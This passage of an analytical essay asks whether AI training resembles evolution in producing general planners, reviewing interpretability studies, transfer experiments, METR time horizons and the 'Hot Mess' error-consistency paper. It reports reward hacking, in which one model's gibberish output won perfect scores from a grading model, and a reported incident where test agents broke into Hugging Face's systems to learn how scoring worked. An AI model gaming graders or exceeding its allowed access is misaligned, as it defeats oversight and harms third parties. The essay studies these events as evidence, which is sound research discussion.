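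Patel also compared how much a model stores per token during pretraining and when reading its context. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, he estimated that pretraining leaves about 0.07 bits in the parameters for each token of text. Each token the model reads in its context adds about 320 kilobytes to its working memory, some 35 million times as much. This fits the idea that pretraining compresses experience severely, as genes do, while the context holds the details of one "life". But the larger memory doesn't necessarily mean more learning, because a single word can't contain 320 kilobytes of information. Most of that space must hold intermediate results and repetition.

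Reinforcement learning does not clearly correspond to either evolution or learning within a lifetime. Developers carry it out after pretraining, and it changes the same parameters. It rewards results, as evolution does, but it starts with a model that already has abilities, much as a person does when learning something new.

### Engineers in evolution's place

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks engineers play the role that evolution played for humans, except that engineers design things on purpose. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he uses the example of a system that learns to play Pac-Man. The program that engineers write to train the system corresponds to the human genome, running the program corresponds to growing up, and the trained player corresponds to an adult.

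Byrnes was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can learn and reason across as many subjects as a person can. He says the comparison with evolution makes three assumptions about how AGI will arise. The first is that an automated search finds the algorithm that does the thinking. The second is that the search does most of the design, so engineers who look at the result can't say how it works. The third is that the finished system can think without the search still running, just as a person can work out a hard question without any further evolution. Byrnes expects at least one of these assumptions to prove false.

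Byrnes's reasons are partly historical. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds and designed a flying machine, rather than generating thousands of variants and keeping the best. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms. He thinks it makes sense for people to design the learning algorithm and for automated search to find things that are quick to run but too complicated for anyone to write down, such as a procedure for recognising lorries in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run on a supercomputer but rests on a few simple principles.

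Time is another obstacle. Each trial could take months if it has to run until the system has learned about the world from scratch. A search that produces one result every few months provides very little information, and engineers would hardly wait decades for it to finish when they could look at what went wrong and fix it themselves.

One reader objected that a group led by John Co-Reyes had used an evolutionary search in 2021 to rediscover temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen among fewer than 2<sup>104</sup> candidates, so it could have supplied at most 104 bits of the design. People had written the thousands of lines of surrounding code and made sure that the known method was among the candidates.

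This is a good argument against using human evolution as evidence about gradient descent, but it doesn't make AI planners less likely. Byrnes expects engineers to write a learning algorithm somewhat like the one he attributes to the neocortex, which builds a predictive model of the world and takes foresighted actions that tend to bring reward. If they succeeded, they would have built a planner deliberately. Byrnes says he has no idea whether this approach would make safe AI easier or harder to build than an automated search would.

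### A planner inside the network

Several readers replied that training already does more of the design than Byrnes thought. One pointed out that machine learning, unlike aircraft design, has always relied on enormous automated searches, and that the algorithms inside trained networks have improved greatly even though the training algorithms have changed little. Another said that reinforcement learning shapes the large-scale structure of a network much as evolution shaped the brain, for example by devoting some layers to vision. This reader added that it might eventually shape how the network learns. A third cited in-context learning in GPT-3, which no engineer wrote.

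Byrnes accepted that GPT-3 learns in a limited sense, but he thought it could not keep adding to its knowledge indefinitely without more training, if only because its context is limited. He agreed that the comparison with evolution might hold if training produced a system that started with a lot of knowledge and could expand it without further training.

He had two reasons to doubt that this would happen. First, training that builds up knowledge makes learning less useful, because a system that already contains what is in a biology textbook gains less from being able to study one. Second, gradient descent and the network would each have to solve the problem of understanding new things, gradient descent by storing its results in parameters and the network without changing those parameters.

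The first difficulty is smaller for language models than he suggests, since a model still has to learn from the opening pages of an unfamiliar document to predict the rest. The second has not prevented models from doing some search. Patel describes models that try one approach to a problem, identify it as wrong and start again with another, within the context. Engineers don't write those steps, so gradient descent has produced some outcome-directed search inside a model, as the comparison with evolution would suggest.

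It had a lot of help, however, from human text, which contained many examples of people trying something, finding a mistake and starting again. Byrnes doubted that a network could come up with tree search, the systematic exploration of branching possibilities, if no human had ever thought of it. Experiments on models trained on human text can't settle this, because people have already described tree search at length.

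### Is strong optimisation enough?

Perhaps these differences don't matter, because the argument only requires that evolution and AI training both optimise strongly for results. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) criticises using evolution to predict an AI's goals, partly because evolution produces a type of organism whereas a training run produces an actual AI. A reader responded with a version of the argument from strong optimisation, which can do without evolution because humans are only one example among others. On this view, if a training process adjusts a huge number of parameters until the loss is low, the low loss doesn't show how the network achieves it, so nobody can confidently predict what the network will do in unfamiliar situations.

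This is reasonable, but it is a reason to be uncertain about what is inside a network. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that the network will tend to contain a general planner.

Strong optimisation isn't enough to produce general planning. Dairy cows give several times as much milk as they did a century ago, partly because farmers have bred from the best milkers, but there is no sign that they plan better. Developers also optimise image classifiers heavily without producing planners. Yudkowsky would answer that producing milk and labelling pictures are not the kind of hard problem he means.

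The comparison therefore holds only if training has suitable tasks, strong optimisation and a path from its starting point to a planner. Natural selection reached a planner from an ape's brain. Whether gradient descent will reach one from a randomly initialised network, or from a model trained on human text, depends on how the two processes search.

### Differences that bear on planning

Natural selection gains little information from each generation. In a simple model in which half the young survive to breed, it gains roughly one bit per generation about which variants are better, or considerably more if sexual reproduction lets it sort many genes at once. Pope stressed that it also loses almost everything individuals learn in their lifetimes. In pretraining, by contrast, each prediction is compared with the actual token, and gradient descent calculates which way to move every parameter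 to reduce the error.

Reinforcement learning is closer to selection. Karpathy imagines a model that makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem, of which three reach the right answer. The information in one verdict of "right" or "wrong" is then, on average,

−0.03 log<sub>2</sub> 0.03 − 0.97 log<sub>2</sub> 0.97 ≈ 0.19 bits,

even if the attempt ran to thousands of tokens. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw".

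A process that receives a lot of information can produce a separate answer for each case, which makes a general method less necessary. In this respect, pretraining is less likely to produce general planning than natural selection was. But detailed updates also make complex mechanisms easier to build, so if a task can't be done without a planner, gradient descent should produce one faster than selection would.

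Late feedback also makes planning more likely, provided the learner succeeds often enough to learn at all. A learner that gets feedback at each step can do well by following immediate cues, but one that gets it only at the end has to find steps that help later. In selection and simple reinforcement learning, feedback comes only at the end of a life or an attempt, while in pretraining it comes with every token.

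Karpathy's early work at OpenAI shows why that condition matters. He tried to train agents from scratch to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but they pressed keys more or less at random and rarely earned a reward. He says developers now train such agents successfully, but they start with a language model.

Developers would also like to grade the intermediate steps, but this is hard to automate. Karpathy recalls using one model to grade another's mathematics. The scores suddenly became perfect, but the solutions began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the grading model happened to rate as correct. Until developers solve this problem, much of the feedback in reinforcement learning will come late, which favours planning.

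One large difference is that language models are trained to imitate text by people who could already plan, whereas evolution had no planners to copy. Predicting such text well may require some model of how the writer was reasoning. This makes planning more likely to appear in a trained model, but its appearance is weaker evidence for premise 3, since training may have copied a method that people already had. Training on human text may also produce a model that can write a convincing plan for a familiar kind of problem but cannot work out a plan for an unfamiliar one.

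In *The space of minds* (2025), Karpathy argues that animals face more pressure towards general intelligence than language models do, because animals have many different tasks, their rivals are also improving, and "failing at any task means death". A language model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" remains in use. He is right about the variety of tasks but exaggerates the penalty, since animals often fail at tasks and survive. Every mammal has also faced this sort of pressure, so it can't be enough by itself to produce general planning.

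Pretraining text covers more subjects than early humans encountered on the savannah, although the task is always to predict text. The tasks in reinforcement learning are narrower. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that developers may unintentionally choose tasks that resemble the tests on which they will report results. That would favour specialised skill. Developers can add more kinds of task, which should make general planning more likely, but a planner produced by such broad training would not show that *narrow* training produces one.

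Finally, developers can test a model and alter its training or discard it if it develops in an unwelcome direction, though they still understand little of what goes on inside it. Nobody could do this with early human brains. This control could make general planning less likely if developers wanted to avoid it and could recognise it early. At present, however, most of them are trying to build systems that carry out long tasks unaided. Selection had no such aim, so in this respect AI training is more likely than evolution to produce planners. The resemblance to evolution then matters less, because developers are selecting for planning directly.

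### Ghosts, students and squirrels

Karpathy thinks evolution and AI training lead to different kinds of mind. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, an ability that evolution must have built in. Developers can't rerun evolution, he says, so they train systems to imitate what people have put on the internet, producing something more like ghosts than animals. In *The space of minds* he adds that evolution gave animals drives for survival, status and power. He thinks language models acquire urges to guess what task they have been set and to win the average user's approval.

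If so, human evolution is a poor guide to what AI systems will pursue, though it could still be a fair guide to how well they can plan.

In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy also thought that AI agents would need about a decade to become as useful as an employee or intern. He said they were bad at writing code unlike anything written before and could not keep learning on the job. By February 2026 he was more positive about coding agents, saying that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" and that the newer models had much better long-term coherence and tenacity (Willison, 2026). A planner needs both qualities, and developers obtained them without imitating evolution more closely. According to the notes *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy repeated the contrast between animals and ghosts in a talk later in 2026, but allowed that it might be "a little bit of philosophizing".

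Sutskever thinks the most basic problem with current models is that they generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like an extreme version of the first. He describes asking a model to fix a bug and getting a new bug instead, then asking it to fix the new one and seeing the old one return.

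When Patel asked whether pretraining was more like evolution or more like childhood, Sutskever said it is meant to serve as both but differs a great deal from each. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a pretrained model has and knows far less, but understands what they do know more deeply.

Sutskever thinks evolution may have given people something that pretraining lacks. He recalls reading about a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man spoke well and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions act as a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something has gone wrong before the game ends.

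The case is second-hand. It is relevant to planning because the man could apparently still predict outcomes but had trouble comparing them. If evolution supplied the ability to compare outcomes, a model trained on text might describe several plans well and then choose badly among them. Sutskever thought pretraining might also supply that ability, though he called this "not 100% obvious". He also said a value function only speeds up learning, so a system could do without one if it had enough training.

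Evolved preparation for particular skills can't explain everything people learn easily. As Ojha reports in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, Sutskever thinks it can account for skills such as seeing and moving, but not for how quickly people learn mathematics, programming or driving. If he is right, selection produced a very good general way of learning, which supports premise 2, at least for learning new domains. It also counts against premise 4, because gradient descent had not found anything as good by late 2025, despite far more data. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* dismisses the comparison between pretraining and the evolution of vision and locomotion as speculation. The comparison is speculative, and measuring how far models' skills transfer is a better way to settle whether they really generalise so badly.

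Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models lack the intelligence that even squirrels have. He told Patel in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, in September 2025, that intelligence means achieving goals by learning from the consequences of one's actions. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say next but has no substantive prediction of what will happen after it responds, and that it can't have a goal because predicting a token doesn't change anything in the world. Animals, he said, never learn from examples of correct behaviour, but by trying things and noticing which events follow which.

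Patel disagreed, pointing out that children copy adults and that Arctic hunters have to learn from their elders how to catch a seal. Sutton accepted the point about hunters but considered imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning, and said that someone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence. Sutton's view is hard to reconcile with the evidence about culture. It also treats as a minor extra the ability to build reactors, which Yudkowsky's argument is meant to explain.

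Sutton's objection is much stronger against pretraining than against reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a reward. Patel mentioned that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case. He said that finding a proof is like ordinary planning, and a system can have that as its goal, but the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience. So he accepts that training can produce a planner for mathematics, but doubts that its planning will extend to the physical world.

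Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. If they are right, a planner would have to keep training throughout its working life to cope with new conditions.

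Karpathy, Sutskever and Sutton all expect researchers to invent whatever AI systems still lack. So in their view, as in Byrnes's, people will do much of the work that selection did in human evolution. None of the three expects AI systems to become general just through more of the same training.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* questions whether the comparison with evolution is still needed, since developers can now observe trained systems directly. Similarly, someone estimating the casualties of a war under way would look at reports from that war, however unreliable, before the average for past wars. According to the essay, direct observation has already overturned one expectation drawn from animals, that anything able to converse intelligently would have obvious goals. This is a good reason to give evolution less weight than direct tests. But those tests are on existing systems, and applying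 the results to systems trained much harder also requires an assumption about what stays the same.

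## What trained AI systems show

Researchers can now look for planning directly in trained networks. They have good evidence that narrow training can produce planning, but much less evidence that this planning works in domains that training never rewarded, partly because the most capable AI systems have had very broad training.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls and onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes, through 250 million steps of reinforcement learning. The network had no built-in model of the game and no hand-written search procedure like AlphaGo's.

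Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in 2019 and noticed that it played better when it had extra time to compute before moving. The network could have been using that time to plan, but extra time could also have helped for other reasons, so Bush and colleagues examined its internal activity. They guessed that a planner would keep track of the direction from which it will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict both. The probes had only 160 or 1,440 parameters, depending on how many squares they covered, so they were unlikely to be working out plans themselves. They did far better than similar probes that were given only the board. Across the whole board, the predictions made from the network's activity formed routes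 from boxes to targets.

The routes changed as the network computed. It seemed to extend them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels it began with the obvious route and replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, the routes the probes found came to match its later moves more closely.

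A probe can find information that a network never uses. To check for this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal activity to favour the long one. When they altered the last layer, the network walked the long way in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% when they added random patterns of similar strength. It pushed a box the long way in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% with random patterns. Altering the first layer had less effect on boxes, which the network pushed the long way in 56.2% of trials, compared with 31.5% with random patterns.

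So the network forms something like a plan, which guides its moves. The evidence that it compares outcomes is weaker, consisting mostly of individual levels in which the network dropped a bad route. Still, these findings are much better evidence of an inner search than good play alone. They also fit the argument that a map is better than a list of memorised routes, since Sokoban levels differ and many mistakes are permanent.

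Engineers helped the network by giving it an internal layout that matches the board square by square. They also had it repeat its computation three times before each move, which suits a search that improves a plan in stages. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network of a more common design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) had earlier found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, but did not investigate whether the network could plan more broadly.

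The Sokoban network's planning also generalised to levels unlike its training levels, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or vanished during play. The study couldn't have found transfer beyond Sokoban, because the network can't take any other kind of problem as input.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model can receive almost any problem as text, and it writes its response one token at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, sometimes plans how a line of verse will end before it starts writing the line.

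Researchers gave a language model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how it produced this line, they built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

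They then took 25 poems at random and activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The next line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In one poem, about boxes of books, the second line now described shelves that were "vibrant and green". The same kind of change had no effect at other points in the rabbit poem.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

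Training a model to predict the next word can reward it for looking further ahead. One of the researchers, quoted in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, uses the example of asking what to call someone who studies the stars. A model that answers "An astronomer" has to choose between "A" and "An" before it writes the noun, so it helps to have already chosen the noun.

Other models may not use such information even when they have it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for information about upcoming rhymes in three openly available model families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Probes could read this information at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when they intervened on the internal activity there, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 relied on it.

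These plans are also very short. The models had trained on a vast range of text, including poems by people who chose their rhymes in advance, so the models are poor evidence about what narrow training produces.

### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

Because language models can attempt any task in text, researchers can train one on a single subject and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other subjects. The training method seemed to matter more than model size, and models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains best.

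To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer. Another learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The table gives each version's score as a percentage.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
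|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Questions about planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points, while training by imitation lowered it by 8. Yudkowsky's argument would lead us to expect this transfer, because rewarding results reinforces whatever method works.

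The rise on the planning test is probably weaker evidence that narrow training produces general planning than it appears. Huan and colleagues also trained a third copy of the model to imitate shorter solutions, without the long reasoning. Its mathematics score rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, yet it scored 69.3 on planning, the highest of all. So the gain in planning didn't depend on getting better at mathematics. The original model hadn't been trained to answer questions, and it may have lost most of its marks by not giving answers in the expected form, which almost any further training would fix.

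The planning test also strongly affects the study's main measure of transfer. Huan and colleagues divide a model's average relative gain on other reasoning tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. This ratio is about 80% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but the scores they list give about 15% when the planning test is excluded.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model less than imitation did. In one test, the original model ranked the words that each trained model chose. On an algebra puzzle, the ranking differed at 15 points in the answer from the model trained by reinforcement learning and at 390 points in the answer from a model trained by imitation. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly helped the model use abilities it already had from pretraining. It is less surprising for a model pretrained on a lot of code to improve at programming after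 practising mathematics than for the descendants of apes to build reactors.

Another 2025 study, by Chuxuan Hu and colleagues, however, found that the gains from reinforcement learning carried over inconsistently and could vanish in subjects that required a different kind of reasoning. This fits Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people. Current evidence therefore supports some transfer between related subjects, such as mathematics and programming, but does not show that training on one of them produces a general planner.

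### GPT-3 and the agents that followed

In their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. Ngo thought it was some evidence that a system can reason without pursuing goals, since GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing any. He accepted that it also supported Yudkowsky's side of his debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued was possible in that debate.

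But Yudkowsky also saw GPT-3 as a huge collection of memorised shallow patterns. He suspected that "Stack More Layers alone", meaning building larger models of the same kind, would not produce true AGI, because training had not yet reached deep enough ways of solving problems. Ngo said he would have been significantly less optimistic if developers had been unable to get language models to reason without first training them to act in complex reinforcement learning environments.

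Ngo and Yudkowsky have both turned out to be partly right. Larger models did get better at reasoning without becoming noticeably more driven, as Ngo expected. But developers also added reinforcement learning, first on problems with checkable answers and then on long tasks with tools, and the models became much more persistent. Yudkowsky suspected that this sort of change would be needed, although nobody has tested his suspicion properly by spending as much on size alone. The change also brings the world closer to the one that worried Ngo, except that the models learned to reason before they were trained to act.

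METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Two months later METR corrected its calculations, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

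The horizon is measured in hours of human work, so a model with a 16-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 16 hours. It may know things that a person would have to look up, or try many approaches quickly. It also fails half its attempts at tasks of that length. Even so, it would be hard to finish a day's skilled work without setting intermediate goals and recovering from mistakes, and GPT-3 could do very little of either.

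In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how the test was scored.

It is hard to deny that these agents behave in goal-directed ways, but they are weak evidence about narrow training because their underlying models trained on an enormous range of text and then on many kinds of long task. They were trained to plan over long ranges, so their ability to do so doesn't show that narrower training would produce it. Their training is more like Ngo's thought experiment, in which breeders select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, than like natural selection on the savannah.

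The agents also do not show whether a system that plans for long periods has lasting goals of its own. In 2023 Soares replied to people who thought language models had refuted his expectations by showing so few signs of wanting anything. He said the models were also bad at long tasks, and that this was more or less the same fact. He reasoned that the world is too complicated for anyone to write out a full plan in advance, so a system that finishes a long project has to keep steering back towards its target as obstacles come up, and this steering is what he means by wanting.

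Christiano objected that a language model could already do this on request. It can suggest a way to achieve something and, if an obstacle appears, a way around it. But the user can change the target by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about dangerous AI depend on goals that people can't easily control or discover by testing. Christiano did expect more powerful systems to want things, but not because they could handle long tasks. He thought a system trained to get high reward in many different situations would be especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it.

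Later developments have supported Soares's prediction that persistence would come with longer tasks. The Hugging Face incident fits Christiano's account at least as well, since agents trained for high scores apparently went to great lengths to learn how a test was scored. But his account attributes much of this behavior to the breadth of the training, so the incident is even less useful as evidence about narrow training.

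### Do larger models make more consistent errors?

An AI system that resisted correction would have to pursue the same wrong goal fairly steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models fail in that way or just unpredictably. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

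Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 103, 105 and 107 is consistently too high. Its average squared error is about 27.7, of which 25 is squared bias and 2.7 is variance, so its error-incoherence is about 10%. A model that answers 93, 101 and 109 has an average squared error of about 43.7. Only 1 of that is squared bias, so its error-incoherence is about 98%.

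Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more inconsistent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

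The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right target before they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

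They conclude that advanced AI systems may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They also have a theoretical reason not to expect AI systems to become optimisers without considerable effort. A language model moves from state to state, and hardly any of the possible systems that do this are optimisers.

A critic replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this reasoning would also rule out language models that write grammatical English, since hardly any possible systems do that either. Training doesn't pick systems at random, and developers are putting considerable effort into building ones that can solve hard problems over long periods. This is a good reply, and the Sokoban network supports it, because ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that plans.

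The critic also objected to the measure. Because it is a share of the total error, a model that almost never fails counts as highly incoherent if its few failures are random, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. The results for model size were mixed at best. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest group.

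One of the researchers agreed with some of this and said that parts of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety, especially for superintelligence. The term "coherence" had caused confusion because the researchers had measured only whether errors are similar across attempts. In their later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and describe the effect of task length as their most robust finding.

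Even that finding may reveal less about the models than it seems to. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, so longer attempts would produce more varied errors whatever model was answering. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes instead that models lose track of information they received early in a long task. Researchers could test this by repeating the information just before the model acts and seeing whether the errors go away.

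A system can plan and still make inconsistent errors, just as someone who plans every trip with a bad map may get lost in a different part of town each week. The results are stronger evidence against the claim that a system that plans will also resist correction, but they come mostly from tasks with a known right answer, which can't reveal much about hidden goals. METR's figures show that models have been completing longer tasks, so errors may be getting rarer even if the remaining ones are fairly random.

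### An experiment that would decide it

To test the default claim directly, researchers could train networks from scratch, without human text, so that the networks couldn't learn to plan by copying people. They could build simulated worlds that share a screen and controls but have different rules. An agent might push boxes in one world, repair machines in another, and grow and trade crops in a third. Each network would train by reinforcement learning in a single world.

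The researchers would vary the difficulty of the tasks and the number of kinds of task separately, while keeping total computing the same. They would then test the networks on new goals in the familiar world, and later in unfamiliar worlds. The networks would need some practice in each unfamiliar world, because even a good planner can't plan until it knows what its actions do. The test would be whether a trained network learns to handle the new world much faster than an untrained network or one trained only on tasks that need no look-ahead.

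Faster learning could come from something simpler than planning, such as familiarity with the controls, so the researchers would also need to look inside the networks, as Bush and colleagues did. If the internal activity that guides a plan for moving boxes also guides a plan for selling crops, the network probably uses one method for both.

Yudkowsky's argument predicts that networks trained in one world will start to plan well in other worlds once the training tasks are hard enough. If Hanson is right that general ability comes from a large collection of tools, transfer should depend much more on how many kinds of task a network has practised than on how hard those tasks were. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on how hard the tasks need to be.

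Repeating the experiment would also avoid having only one human species to study. If general planning arises in 30% of such training runs, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent runs is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 1,250. No selection effect would distort the count, because the researchers would be there to record failures as well as successes.

A negative result would still leave room for doubt, because running any simulated farm is easier than designing a reactor, and general planning might appear only at a level of difficulty that researchers can't yet simulate. A positive result could also mislead, because the same people would have designed all the worlds and could have given them more in common than they realised. Apparent transfer might then show only that the system can handle superficial changes to a familiar task.

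Developers could run a more practical version with existing language models. They would use reinforcement learning to train one copy of a pretrained model only on mathematical proofs and another on many kinds of long task, then ask both to do something like run a simulated business for a year. Huan and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, but they tested their models mostly on short questions, which don't require a model to follow a plan for long. The proposed experiment couldn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from what the model had learned from human text, but it would test Ngo's suggestion that an AI could become far better than people at mathematics without acquiring goals about the outside world. If training on proofs alone made the model much more persistent in running the business, that would be evidence against his suggestion.
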